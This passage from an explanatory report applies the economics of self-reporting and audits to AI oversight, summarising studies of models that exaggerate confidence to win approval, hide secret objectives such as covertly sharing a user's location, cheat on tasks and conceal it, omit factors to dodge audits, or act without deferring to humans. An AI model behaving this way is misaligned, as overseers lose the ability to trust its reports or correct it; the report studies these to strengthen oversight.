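When the fine can't go any higher, the overseer has to audit more often. Rearranging the first approval condition, with no fine for reporting, gives $p \ge V/(V+s)$. For an approval worth $1 billion:

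| Largest possible fine | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| $9 billion | 10% |
| $3 billion | 25% |
| $1 billion | 50% |
| $250 million | 80% |
| $50 million | 95% |

A large company might be able to pay a fine of several billion dollars. A start-up with one valuable product and little money would need an audit nearly every time, so the overseer might as well test every system the start-up submits.

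The threat of prison can make the penalty harsher than any fine a firm or its managers could pay. In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, nobody goes to prison for concealment, because every violator reports. That result depends on audits never making mistakes.

### Audits that make mistakes

An audit can miss a violation or find one where there is none. If audits miss a share $q_0$ of violations, a violator reports only if $r \le p(1-q_0)s$. In the example with 1,000 firms, if audits missed 20% of violations, the authority would have to cut the fine for reporting from $1 million to $800,000 or raise its audit rate to 12.5%.

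When all violators report, the authority audits only innocent firms, so every firm it punishes for concealment is innocent. If 5% of those 80 audits raised a false alarm, four innocent firms would each pay $10 million. Kaplow and Shavell show that mistakes nevertheless increase the advantage of self-reporting. They force the authority to audit more, so it saves more by not auditing the firms that confess.

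For approvals, audit errors make an already enormous fine harder to defend. If 10% of systems are audited and audits miss 20% of hazards, a hidden hazard has an 8% chance of being exposed, and the fine has to be $11.5 billion. If audits also raised a false alarm for 5% of safe systems, a developer with a safe system would face a 0.5% chance of losing $12.5 billion through the fine and the loss of approval. A court that doubted the audit would probably not impose such a fine, and developers would know that.

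### The effort spent on hiding

A developer can lower its chance of getting caught by keeping fewer records or limiting who knows about a problem, which the discussion so far has ignored. *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) summarises a 2001 model by Robert Innes that includes such efforts. Innes found that firms spend less on avoiding detection when they can report themselves. Since this spending is pure waste, reducing it strengthens the case for self-reporting.

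The case for leniency is stronger when violators can spend money to avoid audits. Suppose a violator in the first example can cut its chance of an audit from 10% to 5% by spending $300,000. Concealment then costs it $800,000 on average, including the expected fine, so it won't report if the penalty for reporting is $1 million, but it will if the penalty is $800,000. The lower penalty doesn't make violations more attractive, because the firm could already limit its expected loss to $800,000 by hiding. It also removes the spending on concealment.

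Very large fines make avoiding detection more valuable. If a developer would lose $10 billion when caught (a $9 billion fine and an approval worth $1 billion), lowering its chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $100 million. An overseer relying on such a fine would need to know how good developers were at hiding things.

Innes had pointed out in 1999 that firms that report also clean up the damage, whereas firms that stay silent clean up only if somebody catches them. For a hazard that gets worse with time, this advantage may be worth far more than the saving on audits.

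Self-reporting doesn't always improve compliance. A firm that decides to comply has no violation to report, so it joins the group that the authority has to audit. Deterring more firms means more audits, and an authority that takes their cost into account may settle for less deterrence. Rablen and Samuel find that the outcome depends on competition. If audits cost the same for firms of any size, the best policy with self-reporting leads to less compliance than the best policy without it when a few firms dominate the market, and more when competition is strong. The reverse is true if larger firms cost more to audit. An authority would avoid the problem if it kept its audit rate and its fine for concealment unchanged when it introduced self-reporting, since the same firms would comply as before.

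### Will the overseer keep auditing?

Economists call the general problem costly state verification, a term from Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). He studied people whose income is known only to themselves unless somebody pays to verify it, and found that the best contracts can look like ordinary debt. For example, a borrower promises to repay 100. If it repays in full, the lender doesn't check its books. If it says it can't, the lender checks and takes whatever the borrower has. The unchecked payment has to be the same whatever the borrower earned, because otherwise the borrower would always claim whichever unchecked income required the smallest payment. As in Kaplow and Shavell's rule, the lender checks the claims that would save the claimant money.

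In all such schemes, if the threat of an audit makes everyone tell the truth, the audits find nothing, and the overseer is tempted to stop paying for them. Once developers expect the audits to stop, they have no reason to tell the truth.

In the running example, 5% of systems are hazardous and the overseer loses 9 by approving one. Suppose that an audit costs the overseer 0.1, the fine for concealment is 9 times the value of approval, and the overseer gains nothing from collecting fines. If the overseer commits to auditing 10% of the developers that report "safe", every developer tells the truth. The overseer then gets 0.95 minus about 0.01 for audits, or about 0.94.

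Without a binding commitment, it would skip the audits after receiving the reports. But if every developer with a hazardous system lied, 5% of the "safe" reports would be false, and auditing them all would be worthwhile. In equilibrium, just enough developers lie to leave the overseer indifferent about auditing. If $\lambda$ is the share of developers with hazardous systems that lie, then

$$9 \times \frac{0.05\,\lambda}{0.95 + 0.05\,\lambda} = 0.1,$$

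which gives a $\lambda$ of about 21%. The overseer still audits 10% of the "safe" reports, but its average payoff falls to 0.85.

A higher fine doesn't reduce lying in this case. If the fine rose from 9 to 99 times the value of approval, the overseer would cut its audit rate from 10% to 1%, and 21% of developers with hazardous systems would still lie. Lowering the cost of each audit to 0.01 would reduce that share to about 2%.

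The overseer therefore needs some way to bind itself. A law could fix the share of reports to audit, or a separate body could receive a budget that it may spend only on audits. Jaag (2026), in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, assumes a legal commitment of this kind. In the model, a regulator charges producers for activity that exposes households to risk, and can learn more about that activity from producers' reports if it audits them at random. The more activity it allows, the more it has to spend on audits to deter false reports, so it sets a higher charge than it would if a certificate gave it the same information. An overseer that relies on audited reports may similarly want stricter limits on what developers can do.

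### Audit rates that respond to the reports

An overseer could also wait to see all the reports before deciding how many to audit. If it expected 95 of 100 developers to report "safe" and 99 did, it might audit more of them. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study whether this flexibility helps. One of their examples is a US welfare programme for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency can verify only some of the claims. The agency announces its audit policy, and the applicants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency.

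Das and colleagues prove that flexible audit rates do no better than rates fixed in advance if penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments. For example, if one claim pays twice as much as another, the penalty for making it falsely can be at most twice as large. Each applicant is too small to change the overall pattern of reports, so it responds only to the audit rates it faces, and the agency could have announced those rates from the start. This result may not apply to AI, where only a handful of developers submit the most capable systems and one false report noticeably changes the pattern. Das and colleagues leave cases with few applicants or inaccurate audits for later work.

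Their assumption about the worst equilibrium shows a danger in setting audit rates too precisely. In one example, applicants are indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the agency audits exactly 25% of the higher claims. Kaplow and Shavell would assume that the applicants tell the truth. If the applicants lie instead, the agency's payoff is 0.25, compared with nearly 1.9 if it audits slightly more. An overseer should therefore make honesty clearly better for the developer than lying.

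A fixed audit budget can suddenly stop deterring false claims. Suppose the possible payments are 1, 2 and 3, and the penalty for falsely claiming 3 is 4.5. An applicant entitled to 2 gains 1 by claiming 3, so an audit rate of $1/4.5$ (about 22%) or less won't deter the lie. With 1,000 applicants and at most 222 audits, there is an equilibrium in which everyone claims 3, whatever audit policy the agency announces, because the audits are spread over so many claims that each liar is unlikely to be audited.

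Das and colleagues also consider yes-or-no decisions, like approval. To make lying as unattractive as possible, the overseer should audit all claims above the threshold at the same rate. This differs from Kaplow and Shavell's falling audit rates because every claim that passes brings the same reward. Reports of "no hazard" and "a small hazard, within the limit" should be audited equally often if both would lead to approval.

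### Evidence the developer doesn't control

An audit is less useful when the developer decides what the auditor can see. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI developer that chooses how open its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. The developer's customer can monitor the system, but gains less from doing so if switching to another developer is expensive. The regulator can punish harm only when somebody produces evidence of it.

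In this model, the developer meets only the minimum documentation requirement, because more openness would only help the regulator punish it. It can also spend too little on safety and still meet that requirement. In an illustrative example, the probability of harm is 60% if the developer does nothing. When switching is expensive and no independent auditor has access, the developer reduces this only to 37%. Cheaper switching lowers it to 27%. Adding strong independent audit rights reduces it to zero, because the developer then expects punishment whatever it hides.

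Compulsory incident reporting can replace some of the evidence that the developer controls. It adds an expected penalty of $\mu\rho$ for each harm, where $\mu$ is the penalty and $\rho$ is the chance that an incident reaches the regulator in a form it can act on. In the case with expensive switching, suppose $\mu$ is a fifth of the main fine. Burnat and Davidson's equations then imply that the probability of harm falls from 37% to 19% if every incident reaches the regulator, but only to 28% if half do.

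These numbers are hypothetical, and the model has only one developer, whose risks everyone knows. It also takes $\rho$ as given. If hospitals or users report the incidents, the regulator gains evidence that the developer can't withhold. But if the law relies on the developer to report its own incidents, $\rho$ depends on whether the developer is honest, and the regulator again needs audits and fines to make honesty worthwhile.

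## Laboratory experiments with people and with language models

The models of disclosure assume that overseers draw the right conclusion from silence and that developers expect them to. This is hard to check outside a laboratory, because nobody may ever learn what a silent company knew. In an experiment, researchers hand out the private information themselves, so they can see who hides it and who is fooled.

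### How people read silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling argument with a game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player, the receiver, or say nothing. The sender could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more when the guess was high.

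If everyone reasoned as in the theory, receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender was silent, and every sender with a higher number would show it. In the experiment, senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when the sender was silent.

Jin and colleagues asked the players what they believed and found that the receivers, not the senders, were mistaken. Senders were right on average about how receivers would respond, and they withheld numbers when they expected to earn more by staying silent. Receivers believed that silent senders had better numbers than they really did. They acted on these stated beliefs, so they weren't just careless when they entered their guesses.

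An invented example shows why this stops the unravelling. Suppose receivers guess 2.4 after silence. A sender with a 2 then does better by hiding it, so senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and their average is 1.5. Because receivers don't lower their guess below 2, the sender with a 2 has no reason to disclose it.

The receivers lacked scepticism when they had no repeated feedback. A player who learns the true number after every round soon notices that senders who stay silent tend to have low numbers. An overseer of AI systems gets very little such feedback, because it makes few decisions and a hazard may take years to come to light, if it ever does. A written rule, such as counting any missing test result as a failed test, could partly replace this experience.

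The participants played for small sums, and laboratory volunteers are often students. A professional reviewer might be more suspicious, or under more pressure to approve. So the experiment is good evidence that people can fail to treat silence as bad news, but it doesn't show how badly a regulator would misjudge a developer.

#### What a strict rule costs

A rule against silence also leads the overseer to refuse safe systems. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) simulates an overseer that follows such a rule. Both players were copies of GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI. A "trader" that had information about its own intentions and risks proposed a trade, and a "risk manager" approved or rejected it.

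About half of the proposals were deliberately ambiguous, complying with the risk limits by a margin of no more than 8%. In one condition, the trader submitted only the proposed trade. In the other, it added a short explanation and a set of claims that the risk manager could check, such as whether the trade was meant to reduce risk or to speculate, and whether the risk was within the limit. The researchers varied how often the risk manager audited the claims and how many of the four types of claim it checked.

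Approval of the ambiguous proposals fell sharply without checkable claims. These proposals all complied with the limits, so every refusal was a mistake. With checkable claims, many more of these trades went ahead, and approvals of bad trades stayed rare at every level of auditing.

The collapse is less surprising because the researchers had instructed the risk manager to reject ambiguous proposals that lacked checkable claims. The simulation therefore shows the harm suspicion causes, but not whether a language model would be suspicious without being told to. It's also hard to tell how much the audits deterred lying, because bad approvals were rare even when audits were rare.

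### Conflicting reports and leniency

Receivers have a harder job when several senders each want to mislead them about something different. In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Emanuel Vespa and Alistair Wilson (2016) let senders say anything about a situation with more than one dimension. In theory, receivers could follow Battaglini's approach and rely on each sender only where that sender had no reason to mislead them. This worked in some settings, but usually only part of the information reached the receivers.

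Suppose one developer understates cyber risks by 0.2 and is honest about biological ones, while another understates biological risks by 0.2 and is honest about cyber ones. An overseer that understood their motives would take each figure from the developer that was honest about it and make no error. If it averaged their reports instead, it would underestimate both risks by 0.1. Averaging would also make lying worthwhile, since each developer could shift the overseer's estimate by half the size of its lie.

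In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni, Sven-Olof Fridolfsson, Chloé Le Coq and Giancarlo Spagnolo compared fines alone with a leniency programme for colluding firms and with rewards for reporting. Participants played competing firms that set prices repeatedly and could form cartels.

Fines alone led to fewer cartels, but the remaining ones charged higher prices. Participants used the fines to punish partners who broke the agreement, even though this cost them money too. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. With rewards for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level.

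These results fit the earlier calculation that immunity alone has no effect when the parties trust each other, while a reward can still work. They also suggest that leniency may leave an overseer facing the developers most committed to keeping quiet. But hiding a hazard differs from fixing prices in an important way, because a developer breaks the agreement by reporting the hazard, which leaves the other developer nothing to report. In a cartel, a firm can cheat by cutting its price, and its partner can then punish it by reporting the cartel.

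### The off-switch problem

In a signalling game between a human and an AI system, the human may be the one with private information. In the off-switch problem, a machine wants to do what a human wants but doesn't know what that is. The human first sends it a set of her choices, from which it estimates her preferences. The machine can then carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she either allows the plan or switches the machine off. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Deferring is worth 6 if she always decides correctly, and 3 if she makes the wrong decision 30% of the time. But if the machine were certain that the plan was worth 10, deferring to the same fallible human would be worth only 7, so it would act without asking. In *Why AI Safety Requires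 Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in general that a machine will leave a fallible human in control only if it is uncertain about what she wants. In their 1,000 simulations, a machine that used a single best estimate of her preferences never deferred. The human has no reason to lie in this game, because the machine shares her goals. Benavoli and colleagues add that people look irrational to the machine if they have to choose between options they can't compare. Letting them say that they can't choose would avoid this.

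### When stated confidence wins approval

A language model that reports on its own work is the informed party, and it may not share the overseer's goals. Its behaviour depends on what training rewarded, and rewarding it for winning approval can distort its reports.

In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) analyse an agent that states its confidence before it acts. The overseer approves the action only if the stated confidence is high enough. The agent receives a penalty equal to the square of the gap between its stated confidence and its true chance of success, so without the approval step it would do best by telling the truth.

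Suppose the threshold is 80% and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent. If its true chance of success is 60%, it loses $0.2^2 = 0.04$ by claiming 80% but gains 0.09 from approval, so it exaggerates. It does the same for every task with a true chance between 50% and 80%. If the tasks are spread evenly over that range, only 65% of the tasks it claims have an 80% chance will succeed.

The overseer can sometimes correct for this by raising the threshold. If approval were worth only 0.01, the agent would exaggerate by at most 10 percentage points. A threshold of 90% would then let through exactly the tasks with a true chance of at least 80%. With approval worth 0.09, the threshold would have to be 110%, which is impossible.

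Lovén and colleagues prove that honesty is no longer the agent's best strategy under any approval rule that depends on its stated confidence. The agent can therefore be fully helpful, honest about its confidence and free to act without permission only if it is reliable at all its tasks. Their two suggested remedies, commitment and a separation of roles, preserve helpfulness and honesty but give up full autonomy.

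The researchers also ran an experiment with 540 configurations using best-of-N, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The experiment confirmed all five of their hypotheses, and they reproduced the results on two more families of language models. However, the reward gives exaggerated answers higher scores, so the experiment is better evidence about what such a reward selects than about how often models exaggerate by themselves.

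### Training a model to confess

One way to remove the reason to exaggerate is to ensure an honest report can't hurt the model. Researchers at OpenAI tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025. After giving its normal answer, a model writes a separate "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, this sets the fine for a self-report to zero and adds a reward for reporting.

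OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way and tested it in situations designed to lead it to invent facts, ignore instructions, scheme or try to cheat on tasks. The model often confessed when it misbehaved, and training modestly improved its honesty. OpenAI estimated an average chance of 4.4% that the model would break its instructions and then fail to confess.

That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model had nothing to confess. If a model misbehaved in 20% of cases and hid it in 4.4% of all cases, it would be hiding 22% of its violations.

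The method also depends on telling honest confessions from dishonest ones during training. OpenAI's researchers argue that admitting a fault is usually the easiest way to earn the reward, since a convincing cover-up takes more work. They found some support for this, especially for serious misbehaviour. The argument seems less likely to hold for faults that the grader can't detect, because a false denial would earn the same reward as a true one.

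#### From factual mistakes to hidden objectives

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) asked whether training a model to admit small mistakes would also make it admit serious ones. They wrote 385 school-level questions and paired each with a right answer and a wrong one, making 770 training examples. In each example, the model answers a question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on both the answer and the honest reply, so it learned to give some wrong answers and then admit to them.

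They then tested it on four long tasks unrelated to school questions. In each one, the model received an ordinary job and a hidden objective, with strict instructions to keep the objective secret. In one task, it had to book travel for conference visitors but secretly use only American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. For comparison, the researchers also ran every task without a hidden objective. They made 20 transcripts for each condition and then questioned the model about its objectives, repeating each question ten times.

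The untrained model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model nearly always admitted having one when it did, and it falsely confessed in no more than 1% of cases when it had none. Li and colleagues summarise this with an F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true. The score rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

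It was harder to get the model to state the objective. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least half of the ten interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none.

The researchers also gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it let slip that it had a second objective. In three of the four tasks, this didn't reduce the number of true details it revealed.

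A low false alarm rate matters more when hidden objectives are rare. Suppose every model with a hidden objective admits it, and 1% of models without one falsely confess. If 5% of models had a hidden objective, 84% of confessions would be true. If only 0.1% had one, that share would fall to 9%, and the overseer would need further checks before acting on a confession.

#### What the training changed

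Li and colleagues varied the training to find out why it worked. When they supplied the wrong answers and trained the model only to admit them, it revealed no details of its hidden objectives in any task. So it mattered that the model learned to make the mistakes itself.

They also used very difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong, so its beliefs differed from the truth. When they trained it to correctly call its answers false, the improvement in honesty mostly disappeared. Much of it came back when they Instead trained the model to call those answers true, as it believed they were. The training therefore seems to make a model report what it believes, so a model that wrongly believed it was safe would presumably still say it was.

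The training did not make the model behave better. It completed its hidden objectives about as often as before and avoided detection by another model that monitored its work just as well. Confessions can therefore help an overseer find a problem, but they do not fix it.

#### Limits of the evidence

In these tests, the researchers wrote the hidden objective into the model's instructions. A real hidden objective might develop during training, and the model might be unable to put it into words. The model also had only a weak incentive to hide the objective, since it had been told not to confess but lost nothing by doing so.

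Some of the confessions may have another explanation. To confess, the model had to disobey instructions to keep quiet, and the training made it less obedient in general. In a separate test with conflicting instructions, it followed the higher-priority ones 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. Li and colleagues doubt that reduced obedience is the main reason for their results, but they recommend tests in which an honest model doesn't have to disobey anyone.

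A developer could avoid changing its product by training a separate copy and asking it about the original model's transcripts. Li and colleagues tested this too. It still worked much better than questioning the untrained model, but it revealed fewer details, and cover stories reduced its performance. An outside overseer would also need to be able to retrain a copy of the developer's model, or trust the developer to do so.

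### Auditing only what the model names

A model scored only on accuracy can still have a reason to leave things out if its report determines what the overseer checks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues study this in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), using models that explain their own answers. A model answers a question, then rates from 0 to 1 how much each part of the input, called a factor, influenced its answer. To check a rating, the overseer replaces that factor several times and counts how often the answer changes.

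For example, if replacing a candidate's age changes a hiring decision half the time, the right rating for age is 0.5. The model loses the square of the gap between its rating and the share of changes the overseer observes. With only a few replacements, the observed share is often a little off, so an honest model loses something too. If the true influence is $\Delta$ and the overseer makes $n$ replacements, the average loss for a rating of $p$ is

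$$(p - \Delta)^2 + \frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}.$$

The second part is the penalty for bad luck, which the model can't reduce by changing its rating. The model therefore does best by rating honestly if the chance of an audit is fixed. But if the overseer concentrates its audits on the factors that the model rates highly, as seems natural when audits are expensive, the model can avoid this penalty by rating everything at zero, because nobody will check.

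Take two factors that each have a true influence of 0.5. The overseer can audit one of them, with three replacements. The model's average loss depends on the audit rule:

| Audit rule | Model rates both factors honestly | Model rates both at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Audit in proportion to the model's ratings | 0.083 | 0 |
| Same chance of an audit whatever the ratings | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 10% of audits regardless of ratings, the rest in proportion | 0.083 | 0.033 |
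| 30% of audits regardless of ratings, the rest in proportion | 0.083 | 0.100 |

The model benefits from staying silent under the first rule, even though the scoring formula rewards accuracy. Adding a bonus for each factor that the model names and the overseer verifies doesn't solve the problem, because the model then claims that irrelevant factors matter.

Zhang and colleagues recommend the mixed rule, in which the overseer reserves some audits for factors chosen regardless of the report. This requires no extra audits. In the example, the reserved share must be above 25%, though 10% is enough if the overseer makes at least ten replacements per audit. The example is a hard case because an honest model is most likely to fail an audit by chance when a factor's influence is 0.5. When a factor always or never changes the answer, an honest model has no risk of failing.

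#### Simulated agents and real models

Zhang and colleagues first tested the rules on a simulated agent that always chose the report with the best expected score. They used data from 4,000 cases in which five language models had answered questions about social bias, arithmetic, reading passages and general knowledge. When audits followed the ratings, the agent wrongly rated 36.9% of all factors at zero, although they had some influence, and rated the other 63.1% correctly. With a bonus for naming factors, it exaggerated 63.1% of all factors, the same share it had rated correctly in the first test. This suggests that the correctly rated factors were mostly ones with no influence, and that the agent had hidden nearly all the factors that did have influence.

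In the simulations, the agent rated every factor honestly when the chance of an audit was fixed. Reserving 10% of the audits made about 98% of its ratings honest, and two other accuracy-based scoring formulas gave the same result. The mathematical proof is narrower. It shows that enough reserved audits make complete honesty better than complete silence, but not that complete honesty is better than every partly distorted report.

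The researchers then asked the five real models to choose from a list of possible reports. When the list showed the expected reward for each report, the models overwhelmingly chose silence under the first audit rule and honesty under the fixed one. When the list described only the audit rule, the models were much less likely to adjust their choice to that rule. In games with several rounds and feedback on their scores, they hid more under the first rule, though Zhang and colleagues consider this only suggestive.

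The choice with visible rewards mostly shows that the models can find the largest number in a list when told to maximise their reward. The other results suggest that these models rarely work out that silence would help them. But Zhang and colleagues only prompted the models and did not train them on the scores. Training could teach a model to leave things out simply because reports that did so had scored better.

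A zero rating can also be an honest mistake. In one case, a model identified only one paragraph as affecting its answer, but replacing any of the ten paragraphs changed the answer. In another, a model read about a man's and a woman's job interviews and answered that the man was better at maths. It gave gender a rating of zero, even though changing the genders changed its answer. An overseer who audited only the highly rated factors would have missed both errors.

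The same problem would arise if an overseer tested only the hazards listed in a developer's safety report. Kaplow and Shavell avoid it by having the overseer audit firms more often when they admit less.

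## Field evidence from regulated industries

To spot a false report outside the laboratory, researchers need a second measurement that the reporting firm doesn't control. Depending on the industry, that measurement has come from surprise inspections, satellites or a regulator's own files. In one case, it came from studies that an amnesty led companies to hand over, years after they should have reported them.

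### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to change how plants got their environmental auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited once in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's water and air, and reported to both the plant and the regulator. On paper, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

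Auditors seem to have often skipped the measurements, judging by what they charged. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them.

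The researchers randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
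- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't expect it. These auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors tended to report a narrow pass, between 75% and 100% of the limit, which presumably drew less attention than a very low reading.

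| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks put there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so the reform didn't simply attract more honest auditors.

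About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the highest 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

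This pattern makes sense given how the regulator punished violations. When a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit, and they made nearly all of the pollution cuts.

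#### Which change mattered?

Every plant in the reformed group received the whole package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. The accuracy pay began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling but jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay started. But nobody randomised that timing, and something else may have changed at the start of the year. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants.

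The changes probably depend on each other. Back-checks alone do little if a lenient auditor still attracts more clients, and a randomly assigned auditor may still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings. Higher pay without checks would mostly give auditors more money for the same false reports. So a regulator that adopted only one of the changes, for example to audit AI developers, couldn't expect the same result.

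Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effects might fade if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors, which a two-year trial might not reveal.

### Checks on a known schedule

Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly that day. Air monitoring in the United States gives firms a similar opportunity. Some monitors run every day, but others run on a predictable schedule of one day in three, six or 12, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General (2025).

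Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study what happens when monitors on the six-day schedule are off. The satellites measure haze on every clear day, whether or not the monitor below is running. Because a six-day cycle moves through the days of the week, monitored days include as many Sundays as Mondays over time, so ordinary weekly patterns in traffic or production can't explain a difference between monitored and unmonitored days.

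The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days, by about 1.6% on average. Zou attributes this to temporary cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city risked violating the national standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. Areas that fail the standard face stricter regulation, so local governments had a reason to help.

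A gap of 1.6% means that the monitors understate average pollution by only about 1.3%, but the gap varies a lot from place to place. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, the largest gaps were in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest. The counties with the largest gaps tended to have wood product manufacturing and mining. A regulator could look at those industries first, although this pattern doesn't prove that they caused the gaps.

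A random schedule would be harder to exploit, even with no more monitoring. Suppose a plant saves $1,000 each day it leaves its filters off. If it knows the monitor runs every sixth day, it can run the filters only on those days and never be caught. If the monitor instead ran on a random sixth of days, a fine of more than $6,000 per detected violation would make it cheaper to run the filters every day.

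Local governments that run air-quality monitors can also turn them off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether local governments skip measurements when they expect bad air. They compared the timing of missing readings with pollution alerts, which the authorities issue in advance. At one monitor in Jersey City, the sampling rate fell by about a third on alert days, and they found clusters of monitors with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Accidental breakdowns shouldn't be more common on alert days unless the conditions that cause the pollution also damage the equipment.

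### Do firms that confess improve?

The EPA offers the kind of leniency that Kaplow and Shavell modelled. The Stanford Social Innovation Review explains that under the agency's Audit Policy, firms that voluntarily report a violation can get some penalties reduced or waived if they promise to keep policing themselves. Whether they keep that promise matters to a regulator deciding how closely to watch them afterwards.

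*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators treated a self-report as a sign of good conduct and moved enforcement resources away from the firms that made one. This trust seemed justified on average, because firms that reported a violation and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance.

Because firms choose whether to report, a fall in accidents after a report may have another cause. A firm may come forward because it has already hired a better safety manager, or just after an unusually bad year that would have been followed by a better one anyway. Toffel and Short therefore compared self-reporting facilities with similar ones that had not reported. For example, if accidents fell from 10 to 7 at the facilities that reported and from 10 to 8 at the others, only one of the three avoided accidents could be due to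 self-policing. But the comparison can only account for differences that appear in the records, so it can't rule out that the managers who came forward were already more committed to safety.

This matters less for a regulator that only wants to predict which firms will behave well, because a self-report can be a useful signal even if it causes no improvement. It matters much more for a regulator that wants to encourage more firms to report, because the additional firms may not resemble those that came forward unprompted.

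In a 2008 draft, Toffel and Short reported that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The effect was strong among facilities with clean records, but Toffel and Short found no evidence of it among those with a poor compliance history. A confession from a firm with many past violations is therefore a much weaker reason to stop inspecting it than a confession from a firm with a clean record.

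Reduced scrutiny also complicates the evidence on compliance, because inspectors find fewer violations when they visit less often. A regulator that rewards a self-report with less scrutiny may also remove one of the firm's reasons to improve and to keep the promise it made in return. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short has found in other work that watching firms is more effective than warning them at making them keep their commitments.

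### The amnesty for late reports on chemicals

The self-reports above concern violations of all kinds, but in one case the violation was itself a failure to report a hazard. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to tell the EPA immediately when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. A significant increase in tumours in an animal study is enough, even if the company thinks nobody will be exposed to the chemical.

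By 1990, the EPA had found that some companies were using their own assessment of the overall evidence to dismiss such results. Companies complained that the agency had changed its interpretation of the law and that high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. The Act allowed fines of up to $25,000 per day of violation, so the fine for a study that was ten years late could in principle exceed $90 million.

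The EPA denied changing its interpretation but offered a one-time deal. Its terms, set out in EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), were:

- A company had to register by 2 May 1991, search its files and submit every reportable study it had missed.
- It would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study.
- The total penalty for any company was capped at $1 million.
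- If the EPA later found a reportable study that the company had left out, the usual penalties would apply to it.
- A company official had to certify that the final report was true and complete.

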